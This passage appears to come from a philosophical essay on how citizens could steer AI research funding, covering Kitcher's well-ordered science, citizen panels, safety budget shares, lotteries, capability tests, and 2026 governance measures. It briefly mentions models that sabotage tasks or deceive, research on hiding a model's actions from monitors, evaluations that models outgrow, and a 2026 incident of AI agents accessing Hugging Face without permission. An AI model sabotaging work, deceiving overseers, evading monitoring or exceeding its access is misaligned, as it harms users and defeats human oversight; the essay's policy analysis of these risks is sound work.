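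Excluding everyone with a financial stake would deprive a panel on AI of useful knowledge. An academic can explain how interpretability works, but she may not know that a company tried a promising method last spring and gave up on it. Independent academics could write the briefing and run the sessions, while company researchers only answer questions, after disclosing their employer and shareholdings. The panel could then draw on the company researchers' knowledge without depending on them for the whole subject. It would still have to take their word about results that nobody outside the company has seen.

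Even tutors with no financial stake can differ from citizens in how they weigh the risks of error. Irzık and Kurtulmus distinguish basic trust, which people can place in a scientist who is honest and whose research is reliable, from enhanced trust, which also requires the scientist to weigh those risks as the people trusting her would. Their example is the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Scientists who reject the claim are thinking about epidemics and the health of the whole population. A parent may think only about her own child, who is fairly safe without the vaccine if nearly everyone else has had it. She and the scientists could agree about every study and still disagree about how much evidence of safety is enough.

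A tutor on AI could likewise tell the panel that a method for detecting deception "works" when the panel would want a much lower error rate. The tutor would do better to give the error rate and let the panel decide whether it is low enough.

When experts disagree, organisers usually invite witnesses from each side and have people with opposing views check the briefing. This is a reasonable protection against bias, but the organisers must decide how much time to give each side. Suppose nine experts in ten think a line of research is harmless and one thinks it could lead to disaster. If each side sends one speaker, the panel may conclude that the field is evenly split. If ten speakers appear in proportion, the panel may hardly notice the warning, although a one-in-ten chance that the dissenter is right would be a good reason to listen. The organisers could tell the panel how the experts divide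 and still give the warning a full hearing, but they would first have to decide who counts as an expert, and people disagree about that too.

Kitcher's format has its own bias, since the scientists speak first and last. Irzık and Kurtulmus say that one-way tutoring "smacks of indoctrination". They want the experts to listen to the citizens' objections and learn from them, because lay people sometimes know things the experts don't. For instance, a nurse may have noticed that her colleagues click through an AI system's warnings without reading them. A machine learning specialist could easily be unaware of this, and it is relevant to whether better warnings are worth researching.

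Douglas (2017), in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, argues that citizens need to understand how science works more than they need scientific facts. Facts change, and people who think of science as a list of facts are disoriented when experts disagree or change their minds. She also cites studies in which people who knew more scientific facts were no more likely to accept the consensus on climate change, and in some groups were less likely to. This advice suits tutors preparing a panel on AI, because a briefing on what models can do might be out of date before the panel reported, while an explanation of why two researchers read the same experiment differently would last longer.

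Knowing what kind of disagreement it is hearing would also help the panel. In *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of interest and clashes between worldviews. Some disputes fit none of these descriptions, because informed and sincere people accept the same evidence and still draw different conclusions. King and colleagues warn that deliberation can fail when the organisers present a dispute as two opposing camps without finding out what divides them. For example, an illustrator may oppose a larger image model because it will take her work. If the organisers treat her objection as ignorance and explain again how image models work, they will waste her time and the panel will miss her point.

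There should be a limit to how much education citizens need before a debate can begin, because Gaillard warns that authorities could use such a requirement to postpone the debate forever. The source of funding can also make people suspicious. Scientific American predicted that taxpayers who thought global warming was a hoax would object if publicly funded scientists ran open days about it. A panel on AI safety could meet the same suspicion if the government paid for it, and more if a company did. Meta's partnership with Stanford reduces this problem because it involved a university with a reputation to protect, but Meta still sponsored a discussion about the kind of product it makes.

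### Who gets heard

Good tutors can't make everyone in the room equally influential. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had 94 groups of five people discuss how to distribute income. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, the women spoke much less than the men. When the group had to agree unanimously, the gap narrowed, presumably because nobody could ignore the one or two women present.

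Class and education may matter even more on a technical subject. "Inequality is Always in the Room", an essay on language and power by Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton, appeared in a 2017 journal issue on deliberation from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A software engineer on a panel about AI will know the witnesses' terms, and the other members may defer to him even on questions where he has no special knowledge, such as how much risk is acceptable.

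In the same issue, Alice Siu responds to the worry about inequality. Her research on deliberative polls suggests that groups don't consistently move towards the views their more advantaged members held at the start. This is reassuring about the outcome, but perhaps less so about whether everyone takes part in the discussion. The polls also had trained moderators and balanced materials, and a company's focus group may have neither. Together with the 2012 experiment, her research suggests that organisers can considerably reduce unequal influence if they choose the rules with that aim.

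### Small panels and lasting publics

Some critics object to any temporary panel, however fair. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on mini-publics chosen by lot. It suggests that such panels appeal to engineers because they seem to offer democracy without the struggle for power. In the essay's view, people form their political opinions as members of groups and accept compromises because they expect to deal with each other again, but members of a panel that disbands after a few weekends don't have that reason to compromise.

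Its best example is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. The algorithm weighed factors such as age and medical history, and it could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but patients and donors' families gradually won a place in it. The argument took ten years, much longer than anyone had expected. Not everybody liked the result, but most of those involved could accept it, and by then they had become a community that understood the problem.

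The essay's other example is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota. Its members include 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, about 500 child-care centres, churches and rural groups. They disagree about many issues and negotiate constantly. In 2023 they were part of a coalition that helped pass a large package of social legislation, although its supporters had only a one-seat majority in the state Senate. A randomly chosen panel could not have held that majority together, even if it had recommended the same package.

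Fine (2018), in *Ordinary Citizens vs Stakeholders*, makes a related criticism of Kitcher, whose public consists of ordinary citizens with no expertise or interest in the subject before they deliberate. Fine argues that this choice would defeat Kitcher's own purpose of fighting oppression. The James Lind Alliance instead recruits people because the illness affects them.

Kitcher's defenders have a good answer on AI, which is that organised publics represent people who are already organised. Illustrators, doctors and technology companies have associations, and patients have charities. The people who might die in an AI catastrophe have no association, since that group could include almost everyone, and many of them live in other countries or haven't been born. A random sample of the public at least includes people who have no other way to join the debate. The kidney debate also took a decade,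 and a decision about AI research may not be able to wait that long. The Knight essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement ordinary politics, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

It is harder to say what a panel's verdict should mean to everyone else. Irzık and Kurtulmus say that people who weren't on the panel can assume they would have been persuaded too. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued that this asks for blind deference. A panel may resemble the population when it arrives, but the tutoring changes its members, as it is meant to. A citizen who disagrees with their conclusion can't tell whether she would have changed her mind or been among the members who still disagreed. Lafont would use panels to start a wider public argument rather than to settle it.

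Her objection is stronger for AI than for climate change. If tutored citizens unanimously accept that human activity is warming the climate, their neighbours have some reason to believe it, because scientists agree too. If a panel votes 60 to 40 to triple spending on interpretability, the members' neighbours learn mainly that informed people disagree. The panel's reasons would be more useful to them than its vote, so it should publish the vote along with the reasons on both sides.

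Richardson, by contrast, thinks that citizens can't properly deliberate about what research is for unless their representative bodies have real power to decide important matters. The French debate supports him, since people had little reason to take part in a discussion that the government seemed likely to ignore. Craig (2014) is more pessimistic. In *Citizen Forums Against Technocracy?*, he considers such forums unpromising beyond the local level and fears that they may even strengthen rule by experts. That could happen if a panel mostly repeated what its expert tutors had taught it, because their opinion would then carry the authority of the public.

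The James Lind Alliance suggests how panels and lasting organisations could work together. Patients and clinicians chose the research questions, and then a charity with staff and contacts spent months finding funders. Staley and colleagues found that priorities seemed more likely to become funded studies when partner organisations stayed committed after the priority-setting workshop. A citizens' panel on AI would need a similar partner, because the panel will have disbanded long before anyone revises a research budget.

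## What could citizens decide if nobody can forecast the results?

Before it disbands, a citizens' panel could give officials a rule to apply every year instead of a list of projects. The panel then wouldn't have to predict what any line of research will produce. Kitcher's ideal allows this because he judges institutions by their results rather than their procedures.

### A fixed share for safety

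The simplest rule is to give safety research a fixed share of the budget. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Bengio and colleagues base their figure of one third on the size of the danger and the neglect of safety research, not on an estimate of what the research would yield. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI papers dealt with safety, and Bengio and colleagues think problems such as convincing but false answers are unlikely to go away as models grow. Because so few people have worked on these problems, more work may well help. They admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

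A fixed share looks less reckless in Gan's model than in the toy model, where the best share ranged from nothing to everything as the yield changed. Gan's regulator must commit to one constant split of a laboratory's compute before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The regulator picks the split with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to what a fully informed regulator would have chosen. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, committing early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. Where it does, the increase reaches 5.9 points in the main version of the model.

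The two models differ because the toy model left open how much to sacrifice, while Gan's regulator has already settled how much service customers may lose. The regulator then uses the whole allowance to reduce risk, however well safety research works. So citizens could treat the safety share like an insurance premium and decide how much they are willing to give up, without forecasting what they will get for it. They might still get very little, because Gan's chosen split leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent if the danger continues after the period of rapid development.

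Fixing the safety share at the same level every year also gives up some protection. In Gan's baseline, a constant share of about 15 percent of compute leaves a 58 percent probability of catastrophe. A schedule that starts with more than a third of compute and then tapers off lowers the probability to 51 percent at the same cost to customers, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

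OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share and reportedly didn't keep it. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), citing about six anonymous sources, reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its total never came close to 20 percent. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

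The promise was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute had tripled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would have been about 2 percent of the total two years later. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

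Voters who set a share would therefore have to specify what it is a share of, what period it covers, and what counts as safety. The definition of safety may matter most. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic counted compute that equally served safety and capabilities as capabilities work in calculating its figure of 6 percent. A company with a quota to meet would have an incentive to count that compute as safety work.

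### Spreading the effort

Setting a share of funding for safety doesn't settle which safety research to fund. Kitcher (1990) considered this kind of choice in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, long before he wrote about well-ordered science. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray photographs than with models built from toy parts, so they all use X-rays. But only the models would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chose sensibly, but as a community they would have done better to split between the two methods.

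Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off than if everyone had given up on the theory.

He puts a method's chance of success at p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of researchers working on it. The chance approaches p as n grows, and k measures how quickly it rises as researchers join. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that at most one of two methods can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

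Suppose 100 researchers want a reliable test for deceptive AI models. They could study the computations inside a model or put the model in situations that tempt it to lie. In this invented example, p is 0.5 for the first method and 0.3 for the second, and k is 0.03 for both.

| Researchers studying the model's computations | Researchers tempting it to lie | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
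| 100 | 0 | 48% |
| 59 | 41 | 63% |
| 50 | 50 | 62% |
| 41 | 59 | 60% |
| 0 | 100 | 29% |

With N researchers, the best number to assign to the stronger method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, here about 59. An even split does almost as well, and a funder can choose it without knowing which method is better. Even a funder who used the formula but ranked the methods backwards would do better than one who correctly identified the stronger method and assigned everyone to it.

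Kitcher also shows that ambition can help divide the work. Suppose whoever finds the test will win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has the same chance of winning it. Each researcher's chance shrinks as a method gets more crowded, so some will move to the less promising one. In this example, they stop moving when 72 are on the stronger method and 28 on the weaker, which gives a 61 percent chance of success.

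Real researchers may not divide themselves so neatly. Models like Kitcher's assume that scientists know what everyone else is working on and how each project would respond to more effort. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, an account of his own research, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening these two assumptions changes how the models behave. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division also depends on institutions. For example, a funder could rule that no approach may have more than 60 percent of the money.

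Spreading effort can also leave every project too small. Kitcher considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If each method in the example needed all 100 researchers to reach its full potential, splitting them evenly would give a 40 percent chance of success by his formula, compared with 50 percent if they all worked on the stronger method. Research that requires training large models may be like this.

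Kitcher's argument also doesn't show how to divide money between safety and capabilities research. It works for the chemists because they all want the same answer and lose only time if a method fails. Safety and capabilities research have different aims, and a capabilities project could do the most harm if it succeeds.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which good proposal is best, they could choose by lottery. Fang and Casadevall, who had found that reviewers' scores barely predicted citations, proposed that reviewers reject the unsound proposals and draw winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. In a later survey of applicants, nearly two-thirds of respondents approved of the lottery for these grants, though fewer wanted it for other types. There is still little evidence about whether the winners'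 research turns out better.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw gives a different argument for a lottery in *Feyerabend's Well-Ordered Science* (2021). Paul Feyerabend thought that scientists should keep developing theories that seem to conflict with the evidence, because a strong rival can reveal faults in the accepted theory that nobody would otherwise notice. If so, a theory's poor prospects today are a weak reason to stop funding it. Shaw argues that Kitcher's ideal depends on predicting what future research will contain, and that Feyerabend gives us reasons to think we often can't. He raises the same objection to Kitcher's 1990 model, in which chemists know each method's chance of success. Shaw therefore outlines a system in which funders choose by lot.

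The complaint is weaker if a funder uses the 1990 model only to justify an even split between two methods, because the funder then doesn't have to rank them. But someone must still have reason to think that both methods could work and would benefit quickly enough from extra people. A lottery requires less knowledge, because reviewers only have to recognise a sound proposal.

A lottery reproduces whatever mix of proposals people submit. If 90 of 100 sound proposals are for capabilities research and all the grants are the same size, about 90 percent of the money will go to capabilities, whatever the public wants. Citizens could correct this by dividing the budget among safety, medical uses and other areas, and funders could then draw lots within each area. A random draw is a fair way to choose between two studies of model honesty, but reviewers would first have to remove dangerous proposals,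 such as one to build a model that designs pathogens.

### Continuing only after passing a test

Some research becomes dangerous only as it advances. Citizens could let it begin and set conditions for continuing. Bengio and colleagues want rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. If AI advances quickly, strict requirements apply soon, and if it advances slowly, developers have more freedom. People with very different forecasts could support such a rule. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are fifty years away will expect it to place almost no burden on developers until then.

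Bengio and colleagues would have the government set the limit on risk. The developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system stays within the limit. Experts and independent auditors would check the safety case. Citizens could choose the limit without knowing how the tests work.

Suppose citizens decide that a model may sabotage no more than 1 in 1,000 of the tasks its developer gives it, and that they want 95 percent confidence in this. Experts can calculate that the model must complete about 3,000 independent test tasks without sabotage. If citizens tolerate only 1 in 10,000, it must complete about 30,000. A stricter limit means more testing and perhaps a longer wait for a useful product. Citizens can understand that trade-off without anyone having to predict whether interpretability will succeed.

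A condition of this kind can also redirect research. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for the use of AI to automate AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and talent away from that work. It could use them instead to make automated research safer or to spread existing AI through new applications. Citizens could decide how to balance these two uses, since the choice is largely between more protection and more immediate benefits.

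The calculation about sabotage works only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. They recommend large safety margins, but someone has to judge how large those margins should be.

Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, because it couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* points out that the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic's conclusion therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The staff may well have been right, but citizens who had voted for a limit on risk would have been relying on the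 opinions of a few employees.

Conditions for continuing suit long-term safety research less well. A funder who required results every two years would favour problems that researchers can measure quickly. Du Toit would probably have failed any test geophysicists set for continental drift in 1930. It makes sense to set strict tests for research that could become dangerous and to be more patient when the worst outcome is wasted money.

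### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of how well the country is doing, and that betting markets forecast which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise the measure.

Suppose a government is considering moving $1 billion from capabilities research to safety research. The legislature has agreed to score the state of the country in 2036 from 0 to 100, based on health, incomes and deaths caused by AI. Traders can buy two contracts, each paying $1 per point. One is valid only if the government moves the money, and the other only if it doesn't. Buyers of the invalid contract get a refund.

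If the first contract trades at $62 and the second at $58, traders expect the country to do better if the money moves, so the government moves it. Citizens have chosen what goes into the score, and they don't have to understand interpretability or decide which experts to trust.

The main attraction of prediction markets is that people who know something can profit from revealing it. An engineer who knows that a promising safety method failed last spring could sell the first contract, and the price would fall even if her company never published the result. Markets have worked reasonably well on some questions about research. In a 2015 study by Anna Dreber and colleagues, psychologists traded on whether other researchers could replicate published findings. Market prices correctly predicted the result for 71 percent of 41 studies. But the traders knew they would have the answers fairly soon.

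A bet on 2036 would tie up traders' money for ten years, so they might ignore a small mistake in the price because they could earn more elsewhere. Paying interest on their stakes would help. The government could also have them bet on a score for 2028, but then somebody would have to know whether fewer AI incidents that year meant a safer country in 2036.

Bets work worst for the largest catastrophes. Suppose moving the money would cut the chance of human extinction from 10 to 5 percent. If people survive, the score will be 58 with the move, which would delay some medicines, and 60 without it. If extinction counts as zero, the average score is 55.1 with the move and 54 without it, so the government should move the money. But traders can spend their winnings only if they are alive, so they will ignore the outcomes in which everyone dies. They will pay $58 for the first contract and $60 for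 the second, and the government will keep the money in capabilities research.

Like other conditional forecasts, the prices can also mislead if a frightening accident prompts the government to move the money. Markets seem more useful for smaller questions that researchers can settle within a few years, such as whether a method will pass a particular test.

### Protective research first

When two technologies are likely to arrive eventually, the order in which they arrive can matter more than how much either achieves. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people from them.

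For example, suppose one team is building a model that could help a criminal make a virus, and another is developing a way to detect new viruses early. Suppose also that each year with the model but without the detection system carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster that the system would have prevented. The chance of such a disaster is about 6 percent if the model arrives three years before the system, and close to zero if the system arrives first. Citizens could vote to put the detection system first without knowing exactly when either team would finish.

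Someone must still be able to tell protective research from dangerous research, which is difficult when safety work also makes models more capable. It must also be possible to do the protective research first. Anthropic argues that effective safety research requires close contact with the most advanced systems. The company builds such systems and so has an interest in this view, but the view may still be right. Other researchers think much of the most important work needs only theory or older models. Chen and colleagues' experiments give some support to both sides, because the agents tested their methods on small models but ran on a very capable one.

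Delay can also do harm, because a slower pace means more time at each level of risk. In Gan's model, delay alone does not reduce the danger that comes with each step to a stronger system. Citizens who vote to wait are therefore relying on a forecast that safety researchers will use the extra time well.

### Restricting research

Kitcher's argument for limits on inquiry shows that even a very rough forecast can help people decide whether research should go ahead. He considers a study of whether a disadvantaged group is naturally inferior. He argues that finding no difference would help the group only a little, because most of the prejudice would survive, while finding inferiority would harm it greatly. People are also likely to exaggerate how strong the evidence is when it fits their prejudice.

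Suppose a favourable result would help the group by 1 unit and an unfavourable one would harm it by 20. The study is then bad for the group unless the chance of a favourable result is above 95 percent. Citizens could object to the study without a precise forecast, as long as they doubted that a favourable result was almost certain.

Kitcher nevertheless opposes an official ban, because people would suspect the authorities of hiding the truth and the prejudice might grow stronger. He thinks the researchers have a moral duty not to do the study. A moral duty is a weak safeguard for AI, since one company that ignored it could endanger everyone.

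The same reasoning would justify restricting some AI projects, such as making a model better at hiding its actions from the people who monitor it. The project might help researchers test their monitoring, but the main users of its results could be criminals. The argument is much weaker against capabilities research in general, because the potential benefits are also large. If a more capable model could either save a million lives or cause a million deaths, citizens would need to know the probabilities.

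*Risk and Fear* (2021), by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, discusses when society should restrict research whose dangers are still uncertain. Officials can't add up expected costs and benefits, because nobody knows the probabilities. Banning any research that might cause a catastrophe would stop far too much, since someone can imagine a catastrophe from almost anything, including a decision to stop research that could have prevented one. Pamuk's book *Politics and Expertise* (2021) proposes a science court, in which experts argue opposing sides before a jury of citizens, who decide what to do. For AI, such a jury could ask how the harm would happen, whether anyone could undo it, and who would suffer from delaying the research.

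Governments have restricted research under this kind of uncertainty. In October 2014 the United States paused federal funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review procedure for such research. Scientists still disagreed about the risk, but officials could stop the funding, learn more and change their minds, whereas they couldn't have recalled a virus that had escaped. However, the pause applied only to federal money, and private companies fund most of the research on the largest AI models.

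### What someone still has to know

All these rules reduce the amount that citizens need to understand, but each still depends on knowledge that somebody has to supply.

| Rule | What citizens choose | What someone still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | How much to give up for safety | Which work counts, and whether it does any good |
| Spreading effort | Which problem to solve | Which approaches are plausible, and how many people each needs |
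| Lottery | How much money goes into each pot | Which proposals are sound and safe enough |
| Tests for continuing | How much risk to accept | Whether a model that passes will behave well in use |
| Betting | How to score the country's future | How each policy would change the score, including in the worst outcomes |
| Protective research first | Which dangers to guard against first | Which work protects people, and whether it can come first |
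| Restriction | Which harms are unacceptable | How the harm could happen, and what people would lose by stopping |

Several of these are easier to supply than a forecast of what research will yield. Reviewers can examine a proposal now, and an auditor can compare test tasks with the tasks a model already performs. A betting market requires at least as much forecasting as before, though traders do it instead of officials. Putting protective research first requires less forecasting, but a mistake about which research can come first could mean waiting for a safety method that nobody can develop without the next model.

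Citizens could also combine the rules without predicting which approach will succeed. They might reserve 15 percent of the research budget for safety, cap each approach at 60 percent of that money, and stop work on stronger models if a model fails a test for sabotage. They would not know whether 15 percent was better than 10 or 30, because that depends on the research's yield, but they could still say it was the most they were willing to give up.

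The safety of this plan would depend mainly on the test. If a model could pass it and still sabotage real work, the company would keep building stronger systems with the public's permission. Checking for this requires close access to the model, and most people with that access work for the company whose research would stop if the model failed.

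## Could the public's choice bind the companies that build AI?

If citizens voted for a safety share or a sabotage test, an AI company could ignore them unless something obliged it to comply. The philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto raised a general version of this problem in 2015, arguing that well-ordered science is a poor guide to research as it is now organised because Kitcher takes too little account of how commercial science has become. The US federal government paid for about two-thirds of the country's research and development in the mid-1960s, but companies now pay for roughly three-quarters. Jamieson had already asked, in his 2002 review for Issues in Science and Technology, how the ideal would work for privately sponsored research, patents and multinational corporations.

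Kitcher can reply, as he did to Longino, that his ideal does apply to companies and that, by that ideal, research should not be left to the market. In *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, he adds that entrepreneurs are further from the ideal than scientists, who at least understand why work in their own fields matters, or members of the public, who know their own urgent needs.

This explains what is wrong with commercial research but not how to change it. Kitcher leaves most of that task to social scientists, but he proposes two institutions. One would compile an atlas showing what each line of research might achieve. The other would find out what people need, especially people who are seldom consulted. He describes field workers who were surprised that African herders cared more about vaccines for their livestock than for their children. The field workers came to understand that everyone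 would starve if the goats died.

The atlas and the survey of needs would show a government what companies were neglecting, although the pages on AI would have gaps wherever companies kept their work secret. Neither the atlas nor the survey would oblige a company to do anything. Fernández Pinto's objection therefore succeeds against the ideal as a guide to policy, though not as a standard for judging research. To change what companies do, a government would have to use money or law.

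### Paying for different research

Grants mostly change what people outside the companies study. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with access to computing power for some projects. The fund was about 0.1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development that year. Public computing centres can let academics train models and examine how they work, but those models will usually be much smaller than the leading companies' models.

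Some of the money may also help capabilities research. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on safety, and the government then pays for $40 million of the same work. If the company cuts its own safety budget by $40 million, the amount of safety research stays the same and the company has $40 million more for capabilities. A government could avoid this by funding work that no company would pay for, or by requiring the company to maintain its own spending.

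Governments also buy AI models, and an agency could refuse to buy any model that hadn't passed a test for deception. This would directly affect only what a company sells to the government, but a company that wanted the contract badly enough would do the research needed to pass, while one with plenty of other customers could decline. Research contracts give the government more control because it can specify the question.

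Governments can use taxes and subsidies to redirect private research without giving companies orders. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs that treat rare diseases, generally those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Kitcher expects markets to neglect small, scattered groups like these patients. Companies developed about ten such drugs in the decade before the law and have developed hundreds since.

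A subsidy for AI safety could work in a similar way. Suppose a company expects to earn $1.10 from its next dollar of capabilities research and 90 cents from its next dollar of safety research. If the government pays 20 percent of the cost of safety research, the company earns 90 cents for every 80 cents it spends, or about $1.13 per dollar, so safety becomes the better investment. But the company could relabel other work as safety research to claim the subsidy, just as it could to meet a fixed safety share.

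The government could instead offer a large reward for a result, such as a test for deception that a team of independent critics couldn't fool. It would then pay nothing for failed or relabelled work. This works only where people can agree in advance on what counts as success, so it would do little for safety problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Checking, licensing and forbidding

In 2026 Illinois passed an audit law for AI companies. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and if they examine training as well as finished models, they can affect how its researchers work, but they don't choose what the researchers study. An audit could still influence the agenda if the law made companies publish how they divide their compute, because the public would notice if the share for safety research fell from 6 percent to 3.

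Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to fund research that would prevent it, without officials having to pick projects. A federal task force is considering whether existing liability law could hold AI companies accountable, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But liability works badly for the largest disasters. At $10 million a life, the value US agencies use, a disaster that killed ten million people would cost $100 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only 1 percent of this, so it would have little financial reason to worry about the rest.

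A licence can cover either selling a model or training it. A licence to sell controls release, but it can also affect earlier research. For example, drug companies need approval to sell a new medicine in the United States, and the regulator requires their trials to protect volunteers. Similarly, if an AI company expected to need evidence that its model wouldn't sabotage users' work to get a licence, it would have to pay for research that could provide that evidence.

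Requiring a licence to train a model would affect research directly, because a company would need permission before it began. The largest training runs are the easiest to identify, but a licence required only for them would not cover most of OpenAI's experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than 10 percent of the company's research compute in 2024.

Legal limits can bind every laboratory in a country, whoever funds it. In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. It acted after an inquiry by a committee that was led by the philosopher Mary Warnock and included people from outside science and medicine. At least half the members of the authority that licenses embryo research must come from outside the field. Parliament didn't have to forecast what research on older embryos would yield, because the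 limit reflected a judgment about what people may do to an embryo.

The oversight of research on human subjects is probably the best precedent for a public choice that binds AI companies. Kitcher thinks societies do better at limiting how researchers work than at choosing what they study. His examples of past abuses are the experiments of the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. In response, governments created oversight systems that deliberately include people with different perspectives.

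But nobody has found a limit for AI research as clear as a count of 14 days. A ban on building deceptive models, for instance, would stop researchers from building the ones they need to test methods of detecting deception.

### Who made the decisions in 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives public officials some of their strongest powers over AI companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Companies that make the most powerful of these models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can evaluate a model and require the company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the law generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so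 the Commission's influence on what companies study is mostly indirect.

Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The industry accord the White House unveiled is one page long. Six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A committee of each company's board is to review the audits.

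Baker Botts note that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the wider industry. President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies set on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January too.

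The dates make a broken promise easier to spot. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies for possible deceptive practices, might treat a broken promise as deceiving the public. But a company could keep every promise in the accord while spending almost nothing on safety research, because the commitments cover how it controls its models, not how it divides its budget.

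The companies' own pauses had a more direct effect on research. Incidents in 2026 had exposed serious weaknesses in their controls, including one in July when a large number of AI agents accessed the platform Hugging Face without permission. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it paused training again in September. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. So companies can stop despite competition, at least for a short time. But they chose what to pause and could choose when to resume.

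Employees of AI companies added pressure with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They have influence that the public lacks, because their employers would find it hard to replace many of them at once. But they don't represent everyone AI puts at risk, and some own shares that would lose value if development slowed.

| Decision or action | Who was responsible | The public's part | What it affects |
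|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission, under a law adopted in 2024 | Indirect, through elected lawmakers | Mainly models on the market |
| Illinois's audit law | The state legislature | Indirect, through elected lawmakers | Companies' safety practices |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | Voters elected the president, but Congress didn't vote on the accord | Controls on training and use, if companies comply |
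| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies | No formal part | Some training, for as long as each company chose |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees | No formal part | Nothing directly |

The federal government has also promised some consultation. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring say it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as AI companies, but officials don't have to follow the public's recommendations.

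In September 2026 OpenAI said that "people still set our research priorities". The company was describing how it uses AI systems in its own research, so it was contrasting people with machines, and the statement would be true even if the chief executive chose every project alone. The people are presumably its executives and researchers, who answer to a board and need investors' money. Kitcher would call this arrangement external elitism.

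Public officials have had some influence over who has the final say at OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained conditions that require directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety and security, and that let a safety committee stop the release of a model. These conditions could matter a great deal in an emergency, but they don't give the public a say in which research the company pursues.

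### The case against public control

The most serious objection is that if one country restricts its companies, a less careful rival may reach a dangerous technology first. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with some new system, and a careless foreign rival has a 3 percent chance. If the rival is 20 percent likely to build the system first, the overall risk is 1.4 percent.

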